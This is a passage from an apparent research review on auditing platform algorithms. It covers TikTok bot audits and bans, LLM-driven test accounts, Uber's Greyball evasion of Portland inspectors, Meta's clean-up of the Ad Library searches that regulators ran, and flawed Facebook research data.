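TikTok banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and fifteen more after it had finished. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. The published scenarios add up to 42 accounts, so if all twenty bans fell on those, TikTok eventually banned nearly half of them. Most of the fifteen later bans hit accounts that only watched videos. About two thirds of the accounts were set up that way, so this is weak evidence that never liking or following anything makes an account look suspicious.

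The team mainly suspected that the bans came from its wrongly located proxies. This is plausible, since an account listed as American that connects from elsewhere looks stolen or fake. But the same accounts also ran in an automated browser and watched 250 videos at a sitting, so the cause isn't proven. Whatever the cause, the late bans are a problem for the findings, because TikTok may have begun to suspect those accounts while they were still collecting data, and the team has no way to know when.

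An effect of bot detection can be mistaken for a finding about the algorithm. Accounts placed in France, Romania and Ukraine got feeds very different from those of the American controls, but the German account's feed was similar to the controls'. TikTok had flagged the German account as suspicious, and the account never completed its four sessions. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that the shorter run may explain the similarity. The similarity could also arise if TikTok gives suspected bots a generic feed, or if German and American feeds really are alike.

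The team requested its bots' data from TikTok under the GDPR, which lets people in the EU get a copy of the data a company holds on them. It then compared the files with its own logs. The watch history matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

The team found the same gap in the files of non-bot accounts that had used only the website. Likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected, and following did not seem to work on the website for anyone. The missing entries are therefore probably due to a fault or a choice in how TikTok's website records such actions, and aren't evidence that TikTok had singled out the bots for a shadow ban.

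They can't rule out a shadow ban either. If everyone's likes go missing on the website, a missing like doesn't show whether TikTok suspects a particular account. The matching watch history shows only that TikTok logged what the bots watched. TikTok could log every video and still choose different ones for an account it suspected, and the file doesn't list what a person would have seen instead.

The gap also casts doubt on the finding that watching now matters more than following. If follows never reached the recommender, the audit compared a signal that worked with one that didn't. But the earlier audits also used the website and found that following mattered most, so something at TikTok probably changed, either the algorithm or the follow button. Likes may still have counted. In accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of such videos first fell and then rose above the share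 in accounts that only watched. There is no obvious reason for that if TikTok ignored the likes, but the accounts were too few and too noisy to settle the question.

### Slower sessions and real locations

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues tried to fix most of these problems in a later audit from the same institute, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). They ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the US. Each account ran for nine or fifteen days and browsed for up to about an hour a day, roughly as long as an ordinary user. The accounts waited a second or two before skipping a video, because an instant skip might look automatic and a longer pause would count as interest. The team tested its settings against existing bot detectors beforehand, kept the accounts logged in, and checked before each session that the proxy was in the right country.

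Each account watched videos on one contentious subject, and most also watched any cooking videos that came up. Accounts that started with US politics soon had feeds that were 60 to 80% political. Accounts that started with climate change saw six climate videos at most, and their feeds came to be mostly cooking. TikTok probably treats the subjects differently. The climate accounts' feeds look like what suspected bots would see if TikTok gave them a bland feed, but the politics accounts ran on the same set-up and got plenty of contentious material. Popularity explains only part of the difference, because vaccine videos also faded from the feed even though, by the team's count, vaccine hashtags were about two thirds as popular as political ones.

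The paper is inconsistent about bans. The main text says that TikTok banned none of the accounts. An appendix reports that one account, whose proxy had placed it outside the US, was banned after the first day. The same appendix later describes sporadic bans, many of them around the first login. These statements may refer to different stages of the project. The team does not report repeating the 2025 data request, which would have been useful because the team's accounts liked and bookmarked videos through the same website.

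*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), by Solarova, Mosnar and others from the institute, studied advertising to simulated minors on TikTok. It found that commercial videos matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched adults' interests. Staff watched over the accounts throughout as a precaution, and the cost was one reason the study covered only four topics, one location and ten days.

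An auditor can avoid unreliable proxies by putting the test machines in the country under study. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empire Amplifier*, a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared the site was drawing their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. The team simulated 232 new visitors in the capital, Bishkek, and 232 in Kochkor, a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian. YouTube's recommendations were similar in both places. In another experiment, a simulated child who had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a visitor with no viewing history.

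The location was real, but a standard automation tool controlled the browsers, and YouTube could probably detect it. The researchers used each simulated visitor only once. This kept one test from affecting the next, but it gave YouTube little time to ban a visitor, so the researchers couldn't rely on bans to warn them that they had been detected.

### Phones, copied accounts and language models

About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from phones, and the missing likes show that the website and the app can differ. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) therefore ran TikTok's app on a real Android phone for *AutoLike*. They used each new account by hand for two to four days, until TikTok let it like and follow and showed it ads, which they took as a sign that TikTok regarded the user as real. But ads are weak evidence of that, because about a quarter of what the Slovak accounts saw was advertising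 and TikTok still banned many of them.

Le and colleagues designed an algorithm to learn by trial and error which actions steer the feed most efficiently. It needed thousands of videos for each topic, but TikTok cut the runs short, either because it detected a bot or because it judged that the user had watched too much. The team reduced each experiment to about 150 videos and two actions, liking and skipping. An account that liked sad videos about mental health still got two to three times as many of them as the control. This shows that an account can steer the feed towards such material, but the team did not determine which actions do so most efficiently.

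Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran TikTok on simulated phones and found a way to copy an account's watch history. They recorded the messages in which the app reports what a user has watched, rewrote them for a new account, and sent them to TikTok. The new account then had a watch history without having played any videos. Four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos were shown about as much cooking content as the original, and far more than new accounts without the copied history.

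Researchers can copy an account so that several accounts share the same past, then have each do something different. In one test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not interested". In five separate runs, other copies skipped 200 videos in a row and then went back to watching cooking, and the topic returned to the feed in all five.

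The match between the copies and the original shows that the copying worked, but not that TikTok mistook any of the accounts for a person's. If TikTok had recognised the simulated phones, it would probably have treated them all alike, and their feeds would still have matched.

Many recent bots also use a language model to choose videos. Older bots looked for hashtags on a list and missed every video without them. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues passed each video's description and hashtags to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model classified the video as matching the bot's interest, the bot rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. On average, TikTok began to recommend much more of the subject after 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Pecher and colleagues used a later model and added a transcript of the soundtrack,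 which improved classification of a video's stance by about six percentage points.

The largest of these audits, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. GPT-4o played 14 characters based on census and survey data, and decided for every post whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The share of toxic posts was 39% higher in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, and the share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher.

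The accounts browsed at a human pace from IP addresses that matched their supposed homes, but X still locked accounts until they completed email verification, which the team automated. Morosini and colleagues found no evidence that the losses differed between the groups they were comparing, such as accounts with older and younger birth dates. That makes the comparisons more reliable, but it doesn't show that X treated the surviving accounts like people. The losses may also have been large. The schedule called for about 215,000 ten-minute sessions, and the accounts recorded a little over 200,000 posts, or roughly one per session, so many sessions probably failed or ended early.

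Before using a test account, some researchers check that the platform has responded to it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to lean left or right, then checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether TikTok had learned the leaning. The study retrained accounts that failed and dropped any that failed again. This would remove an account that TikTok had stopped personalising, but would not reveal whether TikTok was showing a suspected bot a milder selection of the same politics.

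In a direct test, an auditor would have a person and a bot do the same things at the same time on similar accounts, then compare their feeds. Mosnar and colleagues came closest to this when they compared their bots' data files with those of other website users, but these files record past actions, so they are a poor substitute for feeds.

### When nobody catches the script

Even a bot that escapes detection gets a feed shaped by its behavior, and scripts can behave differently from people. By default, Mosnar and colleagues' accounts watched every video to the end, up to a limit of two minutes. Zannettou and colleagues had found in real TikTok users' histories that people leave most videos unfinished. Pecher and colleagues used a language model to choose videos that fitted each account's interests, but a fixed rule made the account watch, like and bookmark every one of them, which few people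 would do.

Such choices may affect the results a great deal. Four of the TikTok audits measured how much of the feed matched the account's interest:

| Audit | How the account showed interest | How the team identified matching videos | Matching share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosnar and colleagues | Longer watching, or likes | List of hashtags | About 36% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Searching, then watching in full | Language model | 38–45% |
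| Baumann and colleagues | Rewatching, likes and follows | Language model | 52–67% |
| Pecher and colleagues, US politics | Searching, then watching in full, likes and bookmarks | Language model | About 60–80% |

The subjects and dates differ too, so the table can't show how much each choice contributed. But a regulator asking how quickly TikTok narrows a teenager's feed could get very different answers from these designs, even if TikTok detected none of the accounts.

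Realism matters less for some questions. Kaplan and colleagues state that they want to know what a button does and aren't trying to reproduce human behaviour. Morosini and colleagues argue that their method needs only consistent behaviour that is realistic enough to trigger personalisation. If twenty accounts with one birth date and twenty with another follow the same instructions, a quirk of GPT-4o affects both groups, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes its effect.

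The subtraction works only if the quirk adds the same amount on both sides, which it won't if X's response to age depends on how the account behaves. The study's results suggest that the response may depend on behavior. Changing the age, gender or location had almost no effect on average, but the effects differed between the 14 characters and sometimes ran in opposite directions. A character that behaved a little more like a real person might therefore have produced a different result.

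Estimating what real users see requires some link to real users, as *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* argues. One way to create that link is to train bots on real people's viewing histories. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues took real people's YouTube histories from the ratings company Nielsen. Their bots watched the same videos as each person, with viewing times and pauses half as long. After this training, one bot kept copying the person, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

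Comparing the videos people chose with those watched by bots that followed the recommendations gives an estimate of what the recommender adds to people's own choices. On average, the bots ended up with less partisan videos, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. Auditors who used only an invented extremist would have recorded many partisan recommendations and might have blamed YouTube for them, without knowing that real extremists were choosing even more partisan videos themselves.

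Researchers can also compare bots with people after the fact. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023, with both versions captured at the same moment. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of others, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Almost two years later, Morosini and colleagues found a similar tilt, both for bots posing as left-leaning users and for bots posing as right-leaning ones. The two studies measured different things, and the platform's name and owner-driven policies had changed between them, but their agreement suggests that scripted accounts can at least get the direction of an effect right.

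In Kyrgyzstan, the researchers spent about eight months with 15 families before writing any scripts. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. The sample is small and reflects what the children chose as well as what YouTube offered them, but it came from watching children rather than running a bot. The team also learned from the visits how children find videos, which the scripts had to imitate.

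Few of these methods address the age of an account. Morosini's, Pecher's and Solarova's teams all acknowledge that a platform may treat an established user differently from a new one. Kaplan and colleagues' copying technique might help if volunteers donated their histories and researchers loaded them into test accounts. So far the team has copied only videos watched in the For You feed, because the method can't reproduce searches. TikTok could also break the method by changing how the app signs its messages.

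## What officials saw at Uber and in Meta's Ad Library

The teams that audited TikTok could only suspect that it had recognised their accounts. Uber, the ride-hailing company, admitted to recognising city inspectors in Portland, Oregon, and hiding its service from them. Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describe how staff worked out what regulators were searching for and deleted the scam ads those searches would find.

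### Greyball in Portland

Uber started operating in Portland in December 2014 without a permit. The city told it to stop, then sued. On the evening of 5 December, a city enforcement officer went to a concert hall and booked four Uber cars within half an hour, but all four drivers cancelled. Inspectors could see that Uber was evading them, but according to Willamette Week (2017), nobody revealed how until March 2017, when The New York Times reported on a software tool called Greyball.

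Uber used Greyball to tag accounts that it believed belonged to officials. Fortune (2017) reports that Uber looked for credit cards that seemed to belong to government workers, and that it could ignore or cancel requests made near an enforcement agency. A tagged user's app could show nonexistent "ghost cars" or no cars at all. Uber also used the tool in other cities, including Boston, Las Vegas and Paris.

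An inspector who counted the cars on the map could therefore have counted fakes. One who tried to book a ride would notice the refusal, but drivers also cancel on ordinary customers. If drivers cancel one request in five, four cancellations in a row will happen by chance about once in 625 attempts, which would be good reason for suspicion, but if they cancel half of all requests, it will happen once in 16. The inspector could not tell which rate was closer to the true one without an ordinary customer's bookings from the same place and time.

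Uber said the program refused rides to people who broke its terms of service. Its examples were people who wanted to hurt drivers and opponents who helped officials set up "stings", according to the city auditor's office in *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (City of Portland, 2017). The remark about stings comes close to admitting the charge. A ride-hailing company may well need to protect its drivers from attack, but at least 16 of the 17 accounts that Uber tagged in Portland belonged to government officials.

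The count of accounts comes from Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), which relied on a letter from Uber's lawyers. According to the same report, Uber refused 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. The city's testing was less thorough than that number suggests, because only three of the tagged users requested rides and 26 of the requests came from one account, according to the Portland Mercury. Once Uber had tagged that account, the city could learn little from using it again.

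Uber left Portland on 21 December under an agreement with the city. It returned with a permit in April 2015 and, according to its records, removed the tags then. The US Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation in May 2017 (Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department*, 2017). Portland closed its own inquiry that September and decided not to penalise the company (Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities*, 2017). Uber promised not to evade regulators this way again.

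### Inspections that Uber could not steer

Portland also wanted to know whether Uber had kept evading inspectors after it got its permit. City rules now banned companies from blocking officials, and officers were hailing cars regularly, so they would probably have noticed refusals. But Uber could have accepted their bookings and sent its best drivers, which would have made the service look better than it was.

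To test whether Uber was choosing which drivers officers inspected, the Portland Bureau of Transportation compared inspections on the street with inspections at the airport. On the street, officers posed as customers and hailed cars through the app, so Uber could influence which driver came. At the airport, they walked up to drivers in the waiting lot without using the app. If Uber was choosing the drivers, those inspected on the street should have done better. The bureau had carried out more than 3,500 field inspections since April 2015, including inspections of taxis. It found no marked difference between the two groups of drivers in what they failed, how often they failed, their age, or their length of service.

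This evidence is useful but lacks the drivers' average customer ratings, which a company would probably use to pick its best drivers. When the bureau asked for them, Uber's rival Lyft supplied them, but Uber replied that it kept no historical record of ratings. Airport drivers may also differ from other drivers for innocent reasons, which could mask a deliberate choice. The bureau acknowledged that it had not proved Uber had stopped using such tools.

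The city could not settle the question with its own data. In 2016, before the public knew about Greyball, the city auditor's office found that the bureau did not verify the ride data companies gave it. The auditors also warned that surprise inspections stop working once a company or driver recognises the inspector. In a 2020 follow-up, the City of Portland noted that Uber and Lyft had not reported how many rides they or their drivers cancelled, which an auditor would need to know to tell a suspicious run of cancellations from a normal one.

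Portland also surveyed 60 agencies elsewhere, and 17 replied. Only eight of the 17 inspected cars on the street. Seven of the 17 suspected that a company had used software to obstruct them, and four said they had evidence. One agency said, without firm data, that drivers seemed to take twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the practice was.

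### Searches for scam ads in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library by keyword for scams, such as fraudulent investments and AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. On 31 December 2025 Reuters, drawing on internal documents, described how Meta responded. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces part of the article, and Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) has a longer version.

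Meta's staff saw the regulators' searches as a "simple test" of how well the company handled scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They wrote that within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days of the effort.

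Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from Japan's ruling party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff cited the interview in their account of the results. Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared. Cleaner search results may have helped Meta avoid the rule, but Reuters doesn't show that they were the reason, and the responsible ministry declined to comment.

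Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook", which it used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and elsewhere. Staff compiled a long list of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which left out ads that Meta had already blocked. Whenever an ad appeared in a new search, Meta's systems rechecked it for violations.

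Much of the rest of the playbook is about delaying mandatory verification of all advertisers. Under the plan, Meta would offer voluntary verification a year before a country was likely to act and ask regulators to wait for the results. After six months, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If verification for everyone became law, it would ask for more time. Meta had a large financial reason to delay, since it estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

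Meta also took regulators into account when choosing where to enforce its rules. In October 2024, executives gave Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, a plan to focus on fighting scams in countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, denied that the company acts only when forced.

### Why real deletions can still mislead

Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because Meta also removed them from its platforms. Unlike Greyball, which used ghost cars as a form of cloaking, Meta's library looked the same to everyone, and the deleted ads could no longer cheat anyone. Starting with the popular searches may even have been sensible, if the fake celebrity ads they turned up were reaching a lot of people.

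Stone also said that when fewer scam ads show up in the library, there are fewer on the platform. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but a regulator can't tell from it how much scam advertising has fallen across the platform. A regulator can use a set of searches to track that only if Meta treats the ads they return like any others, and Meta was deleting ads because those searches returned them.

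As an invented example, suppose a platform carries 100,000 ads in one country, and 10,000 of them are scams. The regulator's usual searches return 5,000 ads, or 5% of the total. Because the regulator searches for words that scammers often use, 2,000 of these ads are scams. The company runs the same searches and deletes 1,980 of those scams.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All ads on the platform | 100,000 | 98,020 |
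| Scam ads on the platform | 10,000 | 8,020 |
| True scam share | 10% | 8.2% |
| Ads the regulator's searches return | 5,000 | 3,020 |
| Scam ads among them | 2,000 | 20 |
| Scam share the regulator measures | 40% | 0.7% |

The company has removed scams only from the 5% of ads that the regulator looks at. The regulator's figure has fallen by 98%, but the true share of scams has fallen by only 18%. If the company had spread the same 1,980 deletions evenly over all scams on the platform, the true share would still be 8.2%, but the regulator would measure about 35%. Users might be equally well off either way, but the regulator would reach very different conclusions about whether it needed a new law.

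The regulator could also miss a worsening problem. Suppose scammers now place 3,000 new ads that avoid the words on its list. The true share rises to 10.9%, higher than at the start, while the regulator still measures 0.7%. Running the same searches more often won't reveal the increase.

Nobody outside Meta knows how far the two rates diverged in Japan. Meta's best evidence of a real improvement is Stone's statement that user reports of scams fell by 50% in a year. Users don't find the ads they report by searching a regulator's keywords, so cleaner search results are a less likely explanation for the drop. But the count is Meta's own, and users may stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters sending messages.

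A similar problem arises between countries. Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify advertisers, and Meta's tests found that this immediately cut scam ads there by up to 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in the other countries where they were running. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls, of 96% for ads involving investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but those figures cover a year and only particular kinds of scam, and the government had taken other measures as well. A regulator that looks only at its own country can't tell how many of the missing ads have moved abroad.

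### Official responses and lawsuits in 2026

Before the article on the Ad Library appeared, the European Commission had asked Meta for details of how it handled scam ads. Singapore asked Meta for a formal explanation after questions from Reuters. Much of the action in 2026 was in the United States. In April, several state attorneys general warned the public about scam ads on Meta's platforms, as Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds AG Warning About Scams on Meta Platforms, Urges Direct Action* (2026) reports.

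The same month, the federation, an association of consumer groups, sued Meta in Washington, DC. The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) accuses the company of misleading users about how hard it fights scams. In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a valid claim (Meta's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The two sides also disagree about Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what others post. The federation replied in July that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

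Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May. The county's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) cites the Ad Library clean-up as one of Meta's strategies "to mislead and stall regulators". The allegation relies on the Reuters article, so it adds no independent evidence, although the lawsuit could eventually force Meta to hand over the original documents. Meta said in a statement to Reuters, carried by the Miami Herald, that it fights scams aggressively because they are bad for the company and its users.

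In September, Meta argued in a suit over scam ads that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. The state's Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta told consumers and regulators it had robust tools against scams, while refusing to use some that would have worked.

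These suits rest mainly on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Portland was able to ban companies from blocking inspectors, but a similar ban would make little sense for the Ad Library, since no regulator wants to stop Meta from deleting scams. Regulators need to measure scams in a way that doesn't let Meta improve its results by cleaning up a small, predictable set of ads.

### Audit designs that would have caught each case

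Portland could have exposed Greyball by pairing each officer with a volunteer who used a personal phone, a personal payment card and an account with no link to the city. The two would have requested cars from the same corner at about the same time, well away from any government office. If Uber had refused the officer ten times out of ten and the volunteer only twice, chance would have been an unlikely explanation. Comparing the cars on the two screens might also have exposed the ghost cars.

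This test would have found nothing wrong in the Ad Library, because an official and a volunteer would have seen the same ads. Regulators there needed to change the searches, for example by holding back some equally suspicious keywords until the usual searches returned no scams. In the invented example, if the held-back keywords had also returned 40% scams at the start, and none of the same ads, they would still return about 40% after the clean-up. The regulator would have to save the results of the first search, because Meta rechecks the ads that a search returns. New keywords would not have helped with Greyball, because Uber tagged the account.

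In both cases, officials also need evidence that the company can't select. In Portland, that evidence was the drivers waiting at the airport. For scam ads, regulators can ask volunteers to donate the ads in their feeds, or use records from banks and the police. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. Bank and police records come late, cover only the victims who report a loss, and include scams that didn't start with a paid ad. But clean search results would be hard to believe if losses that began on the platform stayed as high as before.

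Officials also need their own definition of a scam. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules. They wrote that the rest, which included fake concert tickets and jobs from companies falsely claiming to be major technology firms, broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter. If the police had counted only ads that broke Meta's rules, they would have missed most of these scams.

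An auditor can also place test ads, as Horwitz did for Reuters in November 2025. The ads offered a return of 10% a week, and Horwitz told the agencies placing them that the ads broke Meta's rules. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Horwitz told those who responded that the ads were a test. Some of the agencies rented out accounts that Meta treated more leniently, so the result may not apply to ordinary advertisers. A few test ads can't show how common scams are, but they can show whether Meta's checks stop a bad ad before anyone searches for it.

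## Official research data checked against independent collection

The Ad Library that Japan's regulators searched is one of several tools that platforms offer outsiders as an alternative to scraping. Some of these tools have had serious gaps or errors, which outsiders usually found by comparing the official data with data from another source, often a scraper.

### Political ads missing from Facebook's library

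Facebook presents its ad library as a way to hold political advertisers, and Facebook itself, to account. It keeps political ads there for seven years, with the name of whoever paid and rough figures for cost and audience. Advertisers have to declare these ads, and Facebook looks for any they haven't declared. If Facebook misses one, it handles it as an ordinary ad and removes it from the library as soon as it stops running, so an auditor can't find it there later.

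During Brazil's 2018 election campaign, Silva and colleagues collected ads directly from Facebook users. Their system, described in *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), learned from declared political ads to recognise undeclared ones. It found 835 undeclared political ads among 38,110 ads, or 2.2%. Some advertisers had included the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires but hadn't declared the ad to Facebook, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to hide.

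In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues checked far more ads. The library's API returned only ads that Facebook already knew to be political, but its website listed all of an advertiser's current ads, so the team scraped the website about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers that had run at least one political ad, and looked up each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had relabelled it.

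Facebook labelled 72,678 ads as political within two weeks that advertisers hadn't declared as political. It missed 116,963 from plainly political advertisers, whose ads all count as political under Facebook's rules. The team also checked 300 of the labelled ads from the United States and judged that 55% weren't political by Facebook's definition. Seventy-three of the 300 only advertised a product or service. If the error rate was the same worldwide, Facebook caught only about 22% of the undeclared political ads. In some countries it missed political advertisers' ads up to 53 times as often as in the United States.

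The scraper also missed ads. The website might report that an advertiser had more than 50,000 ads, but it would load no more than 7,800 of them at a time. Mainly for this reason, the team missed about a fifth of the observations it should have made. When it later queried the API, it found about a million political ads that the scraper hadn't collected. The team also took its list of advertisers from Facebook's reports on political ads, so it never checked advertisers that Facebook had missed entirely, and the real number of missed ads is probably higher. The website was also run by Facebook, and the team couldn't confirm that it listed every ad.

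Facebook probably wasn't trying to hide political ads. It also took down tens of thousands of legitimate ads from paying customers, which it had no reason to do, and Le Pochat and colleagues blame the errors partly on poor adaptation to individual countries. But Facebook chooses to drop ordinary ads once they stop running, so outsiders can check its labels only if they copy the ads before then. Two members of the team, Edelson and McCoy, were the NYU researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled six months after this scraping ended.

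The same rule also erases evidence of fraud. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes scam ads that ran on Meta's platforms before Canada's April 2025 election. Scammers got approval for a harmless ad, such as one for running shoes, then swapped in pictures of politicians to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. When Meta caught them, it often deleted the advertiser's whole page, which also removed the ads from the library. The lab's only remaining evidence was screenshots its staff had taken by hand.

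Search is another weakness of ad libraries, because users look for ads by advertiser or keyword and so mostly find what they already suspect. Meta could clean up its library in Japan because it could predict the regulators' keywords. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission has criticised the search options in TikTok's ad library. The Commission has also found fault with X's.

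### Half of Facebook's American users

Ad libraries don't show which news stories people read on Facebook. Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, aimed to give academics that data with Facebook's cooperation. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, its leaders, King and Persily, announced a dataset of more than 10 trillion numbers that summarised how people had interacted with 38 million links. Users had shared each link publicly more than 100 times.

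Facebook had said that the data it gave misinformation researchers covered all its users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that it included only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the gap because the dataset didn't match Facebook's own Widely Viewed Content Report, according to *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (Tech Newsday, 2021).

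Facebook admitted the error in September 2021. By then at least 110 researchers had received the data and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Persily, who had left the consortium's leadership, called it "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community".

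Facebook said a technical error caused the omission, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). The omission's effect on the results makes that explanation believable. In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study with the corrected data. They compared Facebook's dataset with a representative Nielsen panel and estimated the share of clicks on links from Facebook that went to fake news in December 2018.

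| Source | Fake-news share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen panel, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset as first supplied | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset after correction | 7% |

The missing users clicked on fake news less than the users in the data, so leaving them out made Facebook look worse. The error is therefore unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to mislead researchers.

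Allen and colleagues published the figures of 10% and 7% in July 2021, weeks before Facebook's admission. But they couldn't tell from the gap that half the American users were missing, because other differences between the sources, such as how many people used phones, might also have caused it. Both of the sources Giglietto compared came from Facebook, so a mismatch between them had fewer innocent explanations.

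A larger distortion remained after the correction, although Facebook had disclosed its cause from the start. The dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so fake stories were more likely to pass the threshold. As a result, they made up 7% of clicks in the dataset, compared with 2.5% on Facebook as a whole.

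### The feed that changed during the 2020 election study

To study the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran experiments on people who had agreed to take part. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

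In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The researchers concluded in Science in 2023 that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation.

But the algorithm was unusual at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, which the paper on the experiment did not report. Meta intended the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Journalists and a congressional committee had already described them. Using the links dataset from Social Science One, Bagchi and colleagues estimated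 that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021.

As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, which would make the algorithmic figure 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 7.8%. It would still have reduced untrustworthy content compared with the chronological feed, but by 22% rather than the 41% the paper suggests. This probably overcorrects, because the changes could have affected only the last seven weeks or so of a three-month experiment. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of their effect, and the two papers define untrustworthy sources differently.

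The finding on polarisation is harder to correct. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed harm that the ordinary algorithm does. Data on news links alone are not enough to estimate that harm.

Science published the criticism together with an editorial. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal's editor, Holden Thorp, thought no correction was warranted but wanted people who cited the paper to know of the concerns. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the conclusions. But Bagchi and colleagues had objected that readers of the paper couldn't learn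 what the chronological feed was being compared with, not that Meta had censored the research. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

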